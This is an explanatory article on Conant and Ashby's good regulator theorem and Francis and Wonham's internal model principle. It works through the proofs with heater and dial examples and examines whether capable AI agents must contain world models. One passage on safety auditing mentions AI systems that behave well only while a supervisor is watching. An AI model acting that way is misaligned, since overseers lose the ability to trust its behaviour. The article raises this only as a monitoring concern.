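# The internal model principle and the good regulator theorem as grounds for world models in AI

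## Regulators, models and the claim about AI systems

The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are mathematical results in control theory, the study of how one system can keep a quantity in another system where it should be. Both link success at this to having a "model". Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. It states that if a regulator is the simplest one that minimizes the spread of outcomes, its actions are a function of the regulated system's state. Francis and Wonham (1975) presented the internal model principle in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. They showed that a controller that regulates perfectly, and continues to do so when the equipment changes slightly, must use feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to cope with.

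Writers on artificial intelligence cite both the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani notes that the two results are sometimes treated as mathematical proof that an agent needs an internal model of the world to have an optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has observed). Thobani thinks they provide no evidence for this, because their definitions of "model" are far too permissive.

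### A heater and a room

Suppose an electric heater has to hold a room at 20 °C. Its control unit is the regulator, or controller, the part that acts to keep some outcome as wanted. The room is the plant, the thing being controlled. The weather is the exosystem, the outside process that generates disturbances and that the controller cannot influence. If the household wants 16 °C at night and 20 °C by day, the timetable also belongs to the exosystem, because it generates the reference signal that the controller has to track.

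In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write this arrangement as three update rules. The exosystem's next state depends only on its own present state. The plant's next state depends on the present states of all three components. The controller's next state depends on its own present state and the plant's, so the weather affects the controller only through the room. A system whose next state depends only on its present state is called autonomous. The weather counts as autonomous here because no setting of the heater changes it.

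A controller can drive the heater by error feedback or by feedforward control. With error feedback, it receives only the difference between the actual and target temperatures. If the target is 20 °C and the room drops to 18 °C, the error is two degrees and the controller turns the heater up. With feedforward control, the controller measures the disturbance itself. For example, when a thermometer on the outside wall detects a frost, the controller turns the heater up before the room has cooled.

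Feedforward is better as long as nothing changes. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. When it is 0 °C outside, the room needs 2,000 watts to stay at 20 °C, and a feedforward controller built around that rate of loss supplies exactly that. If a door seal then wears out and the loss rises to 125 watts per degree, the controller still supplies 2,000 watts, the room settles at 16 °C, and nothing in the system can detect the error. Regulation that stays perfect despite such changes is called robust, or structurally stable.

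The two theorems come from work on opposite sides of this choice. Conant and Ashby call feedforward "cause-controlled" regulation and illustrate it with a cow. Ordinarily the cow's skin senses cold air and its body reacts before its blood cools. A centre in the brain generates more heat if the blood does cool, but this error-driven reflex is a backup. Conant and Ashby judged error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation must always get through. They wrote mainly about cause-controlled regulation, though they added that much of the argument holds for both kinds. Francis and Wonham required robustness, which the cow example leaves out, and in their result feedback of the regulated variable is indispensable.

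### Entropy and maps

How well a regulator is doing depends on the yardstick. Conant and Ashby considered asking whether the outcome always falls in a set of good outcomes, or whether its root-mean-square size is small, and settled on a third measure, entropy. If the outcome Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

measured in bits. A room that is always at 20 °C has an entropy of zero. A room equally likely to be at 19 or 21 has an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely temperatures make two bits. If the room is at 20 nine times in ten and at 19 otherwise, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The attraction of the measure is that it works where outcomes have names but no sizes, such as the species of fish in a trawl. It also has a blind spot. Only the probabilities enter the formula, so a room that is always at 5 °C scores as well as one that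 is always at 20.

The other tool is the function, also called a map or mapping, which assigns exactly one output to each input. If the weather can be freezing, cool or mild, a controller that outputs "high" for freezing, "low" for cool and "off" for mild follows a function. So does one that outputs "high" for the first two and "off" for mild, or one that always outputs "low". A controller that tosses a coin on cool days to choose its output does not. An injective map sends different inputs to different outputs, so the input can be worked out from the output. Of these controllers, only the high-low-off one is injective. The output of the controller that always gives "low" provides no information about the weather.

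### Why each pair of authors wanted a theorem

Conant and Ashby wrote for engineers and brain scientists. An engineer designing a regulator for, say, the traffic around an airport starts by building a model, and may fear that a sponsor will call this a waste of time. People had often suggested that the brain works by modelling its surroundings, but as far as Conant and Ashby knew, only as a possibility. A proof that modelling is necessary would tell neurophysiologists what to look for and would found what Conant and Ashby called a "theoretical neurology". They compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, people assumed that whatever the heart did was the right way to pump. Hydraulic engineers have since learned enough about pumping to know what a heart ought to do, and can measure its efficiency against that. Conant and Ashby meant their theorem to provide a similar standard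 for the brain, and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

Francis and Wonham came from engineering practice. Wonham's 2018 retrospective, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces the background to the Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the theory of feedback was well established by the 1930s. Engineers knew that error feedback alone shrinks the final error only if the controller reacts very strongly. Suppose the heater supplies 900 watts per degree of error, with the original heat loss and 0 °C outside. The room settles at 18 °C, where the two-degree error produces 1,800 watts of heating, equal to the heat loss. If the heater supplies 1,900 watts per degree instead, the room settles at 19 °C. It never reaches 20 °C, because the error would then be zero and so would the heating. The usual solution is an integrator, which adds up the error over time, so that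 the heating stops changing only once the error is zero.

Engineers therefore had a structure that worked, but they did not yet know whether a robust controller could do without it. The phrase "internal model principle" was in use by 1974, when Sebakhy, Francis and Wonham published *Synthesis of multivariable regulators: the internal model principle*. The 1975 paper derived necessary conditions for linear systems with several inputs and outputs. The linear theory is usually credited to Francis and Wonham, but Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen also name Davison.

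Later authors tend to conflate the two results. Baltieri and colleagues write that the principle "in some sense" formalises the older cybernetic claims. The heater example already gives a reason for caution, because the 1970 theorem relates the regulator to the state of the system it regulates, while the 1975 principle puts the dynamics of the weather inside the controller. In his 2018 note, Wonham grants that the principle captures only a crude and primitive "intelligence", and leaves learning, adaptation and real problem-solving open.

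### The claim about AI

This section examines the claim that any AI system that does well enough at enough tasks must contain a structured model of the world, whether or not anyone designed one in.

Part of the good regulator theorem's following comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to say in general terms what an agent is. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, introduced that name for results that infer something about a system's internal structure from the fact that a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition selected it for its behaviour. Wentworth counts the good regulator theorem among the existing examples, but warns that all of them have gaps. Such theorems should help answer whether an agent has a world model, what data structure could represent it, and which physical things its variables correspond to.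 Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes a hoped-for theorem that a system which steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Wentworth had not proved it at the time. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) takes up the same problem in Scott Garrabrant's words: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

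Machine-learning researchers have since made the claim more precise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that any agent able to generalise across many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They contrast this with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions and lists Conant and Ashby's theorem and Francis and Wonham's principle as forerunners.

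A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use this example to explain why they do not infer a world model from perfect accuracy, and why their own definition concerns a network's internals. Proving a selection theorem still requires deriving a claim about internal structure from external behavior, and how hard that is depends on what structure counts as a world model. The field has no settled usage of the term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and remarks that even a bare policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.

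### Four demands on a world model

It helps to split "structured world model" into four demands, each added to the ones before it.

The weakest requirement is that the system's internal states carry information about the world, so that someone who could read them would guess the world's state better than someone who could not. Almost everything meets it. A heater's power setting on a winter night carries information about the weather, and so does frost on a window. Researchers usually test neural networks for this with a probe, a simple function trained to predict some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed just because the fact was equally easy to read off the input data, in which case the network has learned nothing by representing it.

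The internal states must also evolve as the world does. If a function f translates states of the world into internal states, then translating the present state and moving the internal state forward one step must give the same result as letting the world move one step and then translating: f(next state of the world) = next internal state after f(present state of the world). A 24-hour timer in the heater meets this requirement without a thermometer if it steps from night to morning to afternoon while the temperature outside follows its usual daily course.

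The demand for parts is that pieces of the internal state correspond to pieces of the world. For example, a controller might track whether it is cold out, whether the window is open and whether anyone is home. It could store these as three switches, or as a single number from 1 to 8, with the eight combinations numbered in a scrambled order and a table for updating the number. Both versions carry the same information and can be updated equally well, but only the first has a part that stands for the window. Li and colleagues discuss a real case, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment.

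Use comes last and involves a causal link at each end. If someone opens the window by hand, the window switch should flip, and if someone flips the switch by hand, the heating should change. Even if the timer controls the heater completely, it lacks the first link, because an unseasonal frost doesn't affect it.

Published definitions pick different items from this list, so two papers can both report a world model and have found different things. Li and colleagues ask for information that a simple function can read out, treat causal influence on the output as a further check, and deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues define a world model in terms of dynamics, as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. They add that their theorem shows that the agent's policy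 encodes such a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

The weaker demands are enough for some safety purposes. Richens and colleagues list proposals that need an accurate predictive model to check whether a plan is safe before anyone carries it out, and a model of the dynamics extracted from a capable agent's behaviour might be enough for that. Other purposes require examining the system's internals. An auditor who wants to know whether a system behaves well only when a supervisor is watching needs some part of the system that represents the supervisor's presence, and a scrambled code has no such part. If the part exists but plays no role in choosing actions, monitoring it will falsely reassure the auditor and editing it will not change the system's behaviour. If it fails to follow changes made to the world, it will be wrong in the unusual situations where the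 auditor most needs it. Goals raise the same difficulty. Wentworth suggests that human goals concern variables inside people's world models more than raw states of the world. If the same is true of AI systems, nobody can identify a system's goals without first finding the parts of its model that those goals refer to.

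## Conant and Ashby's theorem and what its proof shows

The good regulator theorem concerns a single act of regulation. A system is in some state S, the regulator responds with an action R, and the two together produce an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

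### Set-up and statement

The proof starts from lists of possible states S, actions R and outcomes Z. A function ψ gives the outcome for each combination of action and state, Z = ψ(R, S), so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each state s has a fixed probability p(s).

Only the regulator can be chosen. A conditional distribution p(R | S) describes it by giving the probability of each action in each state, so the regulator may choose at random between actions in the same state. Choosing p(R | S) fixes the probability of each outcome, p(z), which is the sum of p(s) p(r | s) over all pairs of r and s for which ψ(r, s) = z. A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R | S) gives a lower entropy H(Z). The minimum can be above zero, because different states may lead to different outcomes whatever the regulator does.

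According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping" h: S → R, so its action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby describe the regulator's actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h", and the theorem establishes no model beyond this mapping.

### The proof

The main step in the proof is the lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Different states may still lead to different outcomes.

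Suppose the lemma fails. Then in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of those outcomes, counting all states, and say that p₁ is at least as large as p₂. Now alter the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less, which moves a probability δ from z₂ to z₁. The entropy changes at the rate

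dH/dδ = log₂ [(p₂ − δ) / (p₁ + δ)],

which is negative, because the fraction is below one. The altered regulator has a lower entropy than the original, so the original was not optimal.

The last step removes any remaining randomness. By the lemma, an optimal regulator can vary its action in state s only among actions that give the same outcome. Always using the same one of these actions leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged, so H(Z) stays at its minimum. Doing this in every state leaves only ones and zeros in p(R | S), which makes it a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense". Simple here means only that the regulator is free of randomness, however many different actions it uses.

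To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) notes that the argument works without this assumption.

The lemma leaves open which outcome each state should lead to, and the best choice for one state can depend on the others. Suppose the heated room reaches 20 °C on every mild day and 17 °C on every freezing day, whatever the heater does, and that on cool days the high setting gives 20 °C and the low setting 17 °C. If half the days are mild, 20% cool and 30% freezing, using the high setting on cool days gives a 70:30 split and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The low setting gives an even split and an entropy of 1 bit, so the high setting is optimal. In a colder place, where half the days are freezing and 30% mild, the low setting is optimal by the same calculation.

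The best h therefore depends on how common each state is. Conant and Ashby noted that if the statistics of S drift slowly, h will have to change with them. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the clearest account of the proof but states that changing p(S) does not change the optimal regulator. That is true when some regulator can bring the entropy to zero, but not for the heater.

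### A dial with four positions

Suppose a dial has positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 arranged in a circle. It starts at 0, a disturbance turns it back by S notches, and the regulator turns it forward by R notches. S is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it has an entropy of two bits, and R can take the same four values. There are 4⁴ = 256 mappings from S to R. The theorem guarantees that at least one of them is as good as any regulator that chooses R at random, so a designer can search these 256 mappings and ignore the infinitely many regulators that randomize. How many of the 256 are optimal depends on what counts as the outcome.

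Let the outcome be the dial's final position, Z = (R − S) mod 4, where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. If the regulator always turns the dial by the same amount, all four positions are equally likely and the entropy is two bits. The mapping R = S always returns the dial to 0, so the entropy is zero. The only other mappings that bring the entropy to zero add one, two or three notches to S, counting round the circle, and always leave the dial at 1, 2 or 3 respectively.

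All four are injective, so the action retains both bits of S. It has to, because the action and the final position together determine S, and when the final position never varies, the action alone must determine it. A regulator that retains only one bit does worse. For example, R = S mod 2 leaves the dial at 0 half the time and at 2 the other half, so the entropy of its position is one bit.

We can check the lemma on this dial. Suppose R = S, except that in state 2 the regulator picks two or three notches at random with equal probability. The dial then ends at 0 with probability 7/8 and at 1 with probability 1/8, so the entropy rises from zero to 0.54 bits. If the regulator always picks two notches in state 2, the entropy returns to zero.

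Now suppose the dial controls a lamp that lights when the final position is odd, and only the lamp matters, so Z = (R − S) mod 2. Then 32 of the 256 mappings are optimal. One is R = S mod 2, which retains one bit of S. R = S is still optimal and retains both bits. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two mappings, since neither involves randomness.

In this version a regulator can also choose between S and S + 2 by tossing a coin. Adding two notches never turns an even position into an odd one, so the lamp stays off and the entropy is zero. This regulator is optimal, but its action is not a function of the state, because in state 0 it is sometimes 0 and sometimes 2. By Conant and Ashby's standard it is unnecessarily complex and not a model. Yet it differs from R = S mod 2, which counts as a model, only by noise that does not affect the lamp, and both regulators' actions carry one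 bit of information about S.

Finally, suppose the outcome is something that neither S nor R affects, such as the colour of the dial. All 256 mappings are now optimal, and so is choosing actions at random. A regulator that always turns the dial by one notch satisfies the theorem, though its action carries no information about S, and so does a regulator with R = S. The simplest regulator is certain to ignore S only if "simple" means something stricter than noiseless, such as using the fewest distinct actions.

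| Outcome | Optimal mappings, out of 256 | Least information about S in an optimal regulator's action |
|---|---|---|
| Final position, (R − S) mod 4 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Lamp, (R − S) mod 2 | 32 | 1 bit |
| Constant | 256 | 0 bits |

### The title against the proof

Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations but has had little scrutiny. Harwood looked for an account of the proof in control-theory textbooks and found none, and Thobani knows of some limited discussion but no detailed treatment. The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper for a blog post in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he offered a guess at its core. The complaint is fair, because the assumptions appear inside the proof, after several pages on other ways to define regulation and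 modelling.

Those pages are still worth reading because they show how Conant and Ashby arrived at a definition so weak that it admits any function of the state. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would call a model. They go on to a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and they find no natural point at which modelling stops. They then turn to mathematics, but find that "isomorphism" has as many meanings as "model". They remark that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

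The proof does not support the word "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, which Conant and Ashby concede in their own comments on the theorem. Virgo and colleagues add that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The restriction on complexity matters if the theorem is supposed to apply to brains or trained networks, because a process that selects only for performance does not favor removing noise that leaves performance unchanged.

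Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". One of Wentworth's objections is that the proof in effect gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state. In the paper's opening diagram, a disturbance acts on the system and also reaches the regulator, so it would be natural to describe the regulator by its response to the disturbance, or to whatever signal it receives. The proof instead describes it by its response to S. Wentworth points out that this is a different problem, and that the paper does not mention the change.

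Once the regulator has S as its input, its action can easily be a function of S. In the first version of the dial, a shaft that passes S unchanged to R would be enough. Wentworth makes the same point about the identity function, which counts as a "model" of its input however complicated the system is.

This part is easy to repair. The proof still works if the regulator receives a signal X instead of S, as long as X determines S exactly. The simplest optimal action is then a function of S even though the regulator never receives S itself. This seems much more like modelling, but it still does not mean that the regulator contains a model.

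Suppose the dial's regulator receives two numbers, A and B, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and S is (A + B) mod 4. The regulator can keep the lamp off by outputting 0 when A and B are both even or both odd, and 1 otherwise, which requires only the last binary digit of each number. It gives the same output for every A and B as a regulator that computes S and then checks whether S is odd, but it never computes or stores S.

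According to Wentworth, the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves as if it first reconstructs the state and then acts on it, whether or not it does so. Harwood calls the result behavioural, not structural, and warns that it cannot by itself answer whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. This is the most serious gap in applying the theorem to AI systems, because the claim at issue is about what those systems contain. Wentworth later proved a different theorem showing that, under further conditions, a regulator must store a model.

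Often the signal leaves the state uncertain, and then the original lemma can fail. Suppose that the regulator learns only whether S is odd or even, and the outcome is again the dial's final position. The lowest possible entropy of the outcome is one bit. When S is even, the dial ends at 0 or 2 with equal probability, whether the regulator turns it by zero notches or by two. Choosing between these actions by coin toss therefore does not raise the entropy. Yet in state 0 the two actions lead to different outcomes, which contradicts the lemma.

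Harwood proves a replacement that handles this. An optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that give the same distribution of outcomes for the signal it has received. If it also has no unnecessary complexity, its action is a function of the probabilities of the states given that signal. The regulator then behaves as if it calculated those probabilities, so this result also describes behaviour.

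In the abstract of the 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby also overstate the mapping, writing that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism pairs off the elements of two systems one to one and preserves the relations among them. The theorem's mapping can merge states, as R = S mod 2 merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. After the proof, they write "homo- or isomorphism" instead. A homomorphism may merge elements, but the term is still too strong because a homomorphism must preserve relations. The states in the proof are entries on a list, each with a probability, and the proof specifies no relations among them. The mapping can therefore be any function, including a constant one. Harwood does not think it sensible to call a regulator with a constant action a model of anything.

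The paper does contain a more demanding definition. For machines with inputs, Conant and Ashby take over a 1966 definition by Hartmanis and Stearns, which concerns how states change. If δ and δ′ are the update rules of two machines, and h₁ and h₂ translate the states and inputs of the first into those of the second, then the second is a homomorphism of the first only if

h₁(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i))

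for every state s and input i. This is the demand that a model's states evolve as the world does, with inputs added. A matching condition applies to the outputs.

In the proof of Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulated system S has a probability distribution but no update rule, and a regulator with no memory can be optimal. Conant and Ashby allow the variables to include earlier values, but the theorem then gives a function of those values, not a law of motion inside the regulator. The proof also does not involve learning, although the paper's abstract concludes that the brain must learn by forming models. As Harwood observes, the theorem is about optimal behaviour, not about how a regulator comes to have it.

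The lack of any dynamics also makes it awkward to apply the theorem to a thermostat. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's explanation, objected that a room thermostat measures the room's temperature (Z), not the weather, so the theorem's diagram does not describe it. Harwood answered that one can draw the feedback loop as a series of time steps, with the temperature at each step feeding into the next. Kennaway did not accept this, because a thermostat works in continuous time. Even if the loop can be drawn this way, applying the theorem at each step yields only a mapping from that step's state to that step's action and does not connect one step to the next.

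### Low entropy and bad outcomes

A low H(Z) means that the outcome is predictable, but it can still be bad, as in the example of the room that is always at 5 °C. Similarly, a hunter who always misses by exactly one metre to the left has the same H(Z) as one who always hits.

A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. By the theorem's standard, a regulator that does nothing is better than one that clears the garbage with mixed success, because the streets are then certain to fill with garbage, while partial success leaves their state uncertain.

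Another reader correctly replied that "good regulator" here means one that keeps the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby explicitly define success as minimal H(Z). Harwood agrees that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name, but defends the measure, arguing that reducing entropy is often necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching a goal.

The heater in the colder climate shows why the qualifier "often" is needed. The low setting on cool days minimises entropy because it makes the cool days match the freezing ones, but a household that wants 20 °C as often as possible would do better with the high setting, despite the greater spread in temperature. Regularity is also not enough to support the conclusion about the brain. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as a regulator for survival, but outcomes can also be very regular when the organism dies.

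A different reply is that preferences can go into the definition of Z. Suppose that whenever the room is at 5 °C someone tosses ten coins, and the outcome now consists of the temperature together with the results of the tosses. A regulator that always leaves the room at 5 °C then has an entropy of ten bits. One that keeps it at 20 nine times in ten and at 19 otherwise still has 0.47. In general, if each outcome z comes with c(z) fair coin tosses, the enlarged outcome Z′ has entropy

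H(Z′) = H(Z) + E[c(Z)],

where E[c(Z)] is the average number of tosses. Assigning more tosses to worse outcomes penalises them.

Minimising this sum is not quite the same as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcome, because the sum includes H(Z). But with finitely many states and actions, using enough tosses per unit of utility ensures that H(Z) matters only when expected utilities are equal. The construction violates an assumption of the 1970 proof, since the enlarged outcome is no longer a fixed function of R and S, but Harwood's version allows this kind of randomness. Entropy can therefore stand in for utility, provided someone first decides which outcomes are bad and builds that decision into Z.

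Wentworth regards the use of entropy as more a matter of taste than a flaw, and prefers to work with expected utility directly. This makes the theorem almost trivial for a regulator that receives S. Each state can be treated separately, because what happens in one no longer affects which action is best in another. A regulator is optimal if, in every state, it takes the action whose outcome has the highest utility. If it always makes the same choice when several actions tie, its action is a function of the state. It is now optimized for good outcomes, and it is a model of the system in the same thin sense as before.

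## Francis and Wonham's principle for linear systems

Unlike the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle is about how systems change over time. Its original form covers linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables' current values. An example with one variable illustrates most of the principle.

### A constant disturbance

Suppose a controller has to hold a quantity x at 0, and x obeys

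ẋ = −x + bu + d,

where the dot means rate of change over time, u is the controller's output and d is a disturbance. The term −x draws x back towards 0. The number b is the strength of the actuator. It is nominally 1 but may drop to 0.9 as the equipment ages. Let d be 10, so that x settles at 10 if the controller does nothing.

The simplest error feedback reacts in proportion to the error. With u = −4x and b = 1, x comes to rest where −x − 4x + 10 = 0, at x = 2. A stronger reaction, u = −99x, leaves an error of 0.1. As with the heater, no finite strength brings the error to zero. A controller can also react to how fast the error is changing, but that adds nothing once x has come to rest. Standard industrial controllers combine proportional, integral and derivative terms, and only the integral term removes the error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019).

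Feedforward control, u = −d, gives zero error when b = 1. When b = 0.9, it cancels only nine tenths of the disturbance, and x settles at 1. Adding proportional feedback, u = −4x − d, reduces this error to 0.22.

The integral controller has a state of its own, z, which accumulates the error:

u = −4x − 2z, ż = x.

The system can come to rest only where ż = 0, which means x = 0 because ż = x. The output −2z must then cancel the disturbance by itself, so z settles at 10/(2b). This is 5 when b = 1 and about 5.56 when b = 0.9.

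| Controller | Final error, b = 1 | Final error, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −4x | 2 | 2.17 |
| u = −99x | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| u = −d | 0 | 1 |
| u = −4x − d | 0 | 0.22 |
| u = −4x − 2z, ż = x | 0 | 0 |

The integrator works for every positive b. If b is negative, as when someone wires the actuator backwards, the feedback pushes x the wrong way and the error grows without limit. Robustness in this theory therefore covers only changes that leave the loop stable.

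It also does not extend to the integrator's own update rule. The gains 4 and 2 can drift without harm, but if z leaks slightly, with ż = x − 0.1z, the system settles at x = 0.4 when b = 1. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) stress that Francis and Wonham let the plant vary, "but most definitely not the controller".

Good performance alone does not show that a controller contains an internal model. In the second row of the table, a controller with no internal state holds the error to 1% of the disturbance, and a higher gain would reduce the error further. The principle applies only to a controller that brings the error to exactly zero.

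### The regulator equations

In the general problem, w is the list of numbers that describes the exosystem, x is the plant's state and e is the list of p errors that the controller has to bring to zero:

ẇ = Sw
ẋ = Ax + Bu + Pw
e = Cx + Qw.

The matrix S is the exosystem's law of motion. A and B describe the plant and its actuators, P describes how the outside world disturbs the plant, and C and Q define the error. In the example, w is the single number d, and S = 0 because d never changes. The other matrices are A = −1, B = b, P = 1, C = 1 and Q = 0.

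Suppose a controller has succeeded and all transients have died away. In a stable linear loop only the exosystem keeps anything moving, so the plant's state becomes a fixed linear function of the exosystem's state, x = Πw, and so does the control input, u = Γw. Since x = Πw, its rate of change is Πẇ = ΠSw. Equating this with the plant's own law, and setting the error to zero, gives the regulator equations:

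ΠS = AΠ + BΓ + P
0 = CΠ + Q.

Here Π specifies a motion of the plant on which the error is always zero, and Γ specifies the input that keeps the plant on that motion. The first equation requires the motion to obey the plant's law under that input, and the second requires it to produce no error. In the example, the solution is Π = 0 and Γ = −1/b, so the plant must stay at 0 and the input must be −d/b.

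These equations determine whether regulation is possible and what input it requires, and they do not involve the controller. If b were 0, no Γ would satisfy them, and no controller could achieve regulation.

### Why the controller needs a copy

An error-feedback controller with internal state ξ has the form

ξ̇ = Fξ + Ge, u = Hξ + Ke.

For the integral controller, ξ is z, with F = 0, G = 1, H = −2 and K = −4. Once the error is zero and stays there, the terms Ge and Ke vanish. The controller then receives no input from anywhere, yet it must go on producing u = Γw for as long as the exosystem runs. It can do this only if its own state changes in step with the exosystem's. Writing ξ = Σw for the settled controller state gives

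ΣS = FΣ, Γ = HΣ.

The first equation expresses the opening section's requirement that internal states evolve as the world does, with Σ translating between the two. The second requires the controller's state to yield the right output.

Σ can still map two exosystem states to the same controller state, but only if both require the same input at all future times, because the controller's output would be the same from then on. F therefore contains a faithful copy of the part of S that distinguishes states requiring different inputs.

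Bin and colleagues derive the same pair of conditions for nonlinear systems. The idea also applies to signals that are neither smooth nor repeating. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) defines the "explicit internal model property" as the ability to generate every signal required for regulation while the error is identically zero.

The argument so far has not used robustness. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* (2016) likewise takes as known that a regulating feedback controller contains a copy of the exosystem, and invokes Francis and Wonham's principle only when the controller must also tolerate arbitrary small changes in the plant. This added requirement rules out controllers that could otherwise regulate with less of a model.

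A controller with no internal state can reach zero error by relying on the plant's own dynamics. Suppose ẋ = u and the target is a constant r = 20. The plant is itself an integrator, so x stays at 20 with no input once it gets there, and Γ = 0. The controller u = −4(x − 20) then gives zero error. If the plant develops a small leak, so that ẋ = −0.1x + u, holding x at 20 takes a steady input of 2. This controller's output is zero when the error is zero, so x settles at about 19.5. A controller that is robust to such changes needs its own integrator, even though the intact plant already has one.

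### One copy for each regulated output

A controller can also use fewer copies by sharing one between several outputs. Suppose two rooms each obey the equation of the first example, with separate actuators, and the same constant disturbance of 10 acts on both. If both actuators have strength 1, both rooms need the same input, −10. A single integrator that accumulates the sum of the two errors, ż = x₁ + x₂, can supply this input through u₁ = −4x₁ − 2z and u₂ = −4x₂ − 2z, and both errors go to zero.

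If the second actuator weakens to 0.9, the rooms need inputs of −10 and −11.1. When both errors are zero, the shared integrator can supply only equal inputs. The system settles at x₁ = −0.11 and x₂ = +0.11, where the errors sum to zero and the integrator stops changing. With an integrator for each room, both errors return to zero.

The same reasoning proves the general claim. While a constant disturbance acts and the error is zero, the controller's state ξ must satisfy Fξ = 0. Small changes in how the disturbance reaches the p outputs change the required input in p independent directions. The set of states satisfying Fξ = 0 must therefore have at least p dimensions, which requires p integrators. The same argument applies to an oscillating disturbance, with oscillating states in place of constant ones.

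Francis and Wonham's theorem applies to any error-feedback controller that keeps the loop stable, brings all p errors to zero for every starting state of the exosystem, and continues to do so after any small change in the plant. Such a controller contains p copies of the exosystem's dynamics, one for each regulated output. Francis and Wonham called this a "suitably reduplicated model", and later work, such as *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024), calls the smallest version a minimum p-copy internal model. The controller needs to copy only signals that persist, since a disturbance that dies away by itself leaves no lasting error.

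The converse also holds. Davison's controller combines p copies of the exosystem, driven by the error, with a stabiliser for the combined loop. Bin and colleagues describe this design as intrinsically robust. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) proves the equivalence for a class that includes infinite-dimensional systems, provided the number of outputs is finite.

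Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, gives a version with a particularly demanding definition of robustness, in which the controller must regulate every plant it stabilises. A controller does this if and only if every persistent signal from the generator splits into a part that dies away and a part that the controller can generate. The proof that this is necessary uses only reference signals, so a controller that follows a moving target needs the model even if nothing disturbs the plant. Laakkonen adds that the condition may be too strong where there are disturbances but no reference signals.

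The error must also be available to the controller. According to *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020), robust linear regulation requires that a fixed combination of the measurements equal the error. An integrator brings the measured error to zero, even if the true error is not zero. If the thermometer in a heated room reads one degree high and the target is 20 °C, the controller will hold the room at 19 °C indefinitely.

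### An oscillating disturbance needs an oscillator

Now let the disturbance in the first example be d = 10 sin t. The exosystem has two states, with

ẇ₁ = w₂, ẇ₂ = −w₁, d = w₁.

With u = −4x and b = 1, x settles into an oscillation of amplitude 1.96. Adding the integrator leaves the amplitude at 1.96. Keeping the error at zero would require the input −(10/b) sin t, but an integrator's output is constant while the error is zero.

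A linear system that receives no input can go on producing this signal only if it oscillates by itself at the same frequency. The following controller does:

u = −4x − 2z₂, ż₁ = z₂, ż₂ = −z₁ + x.

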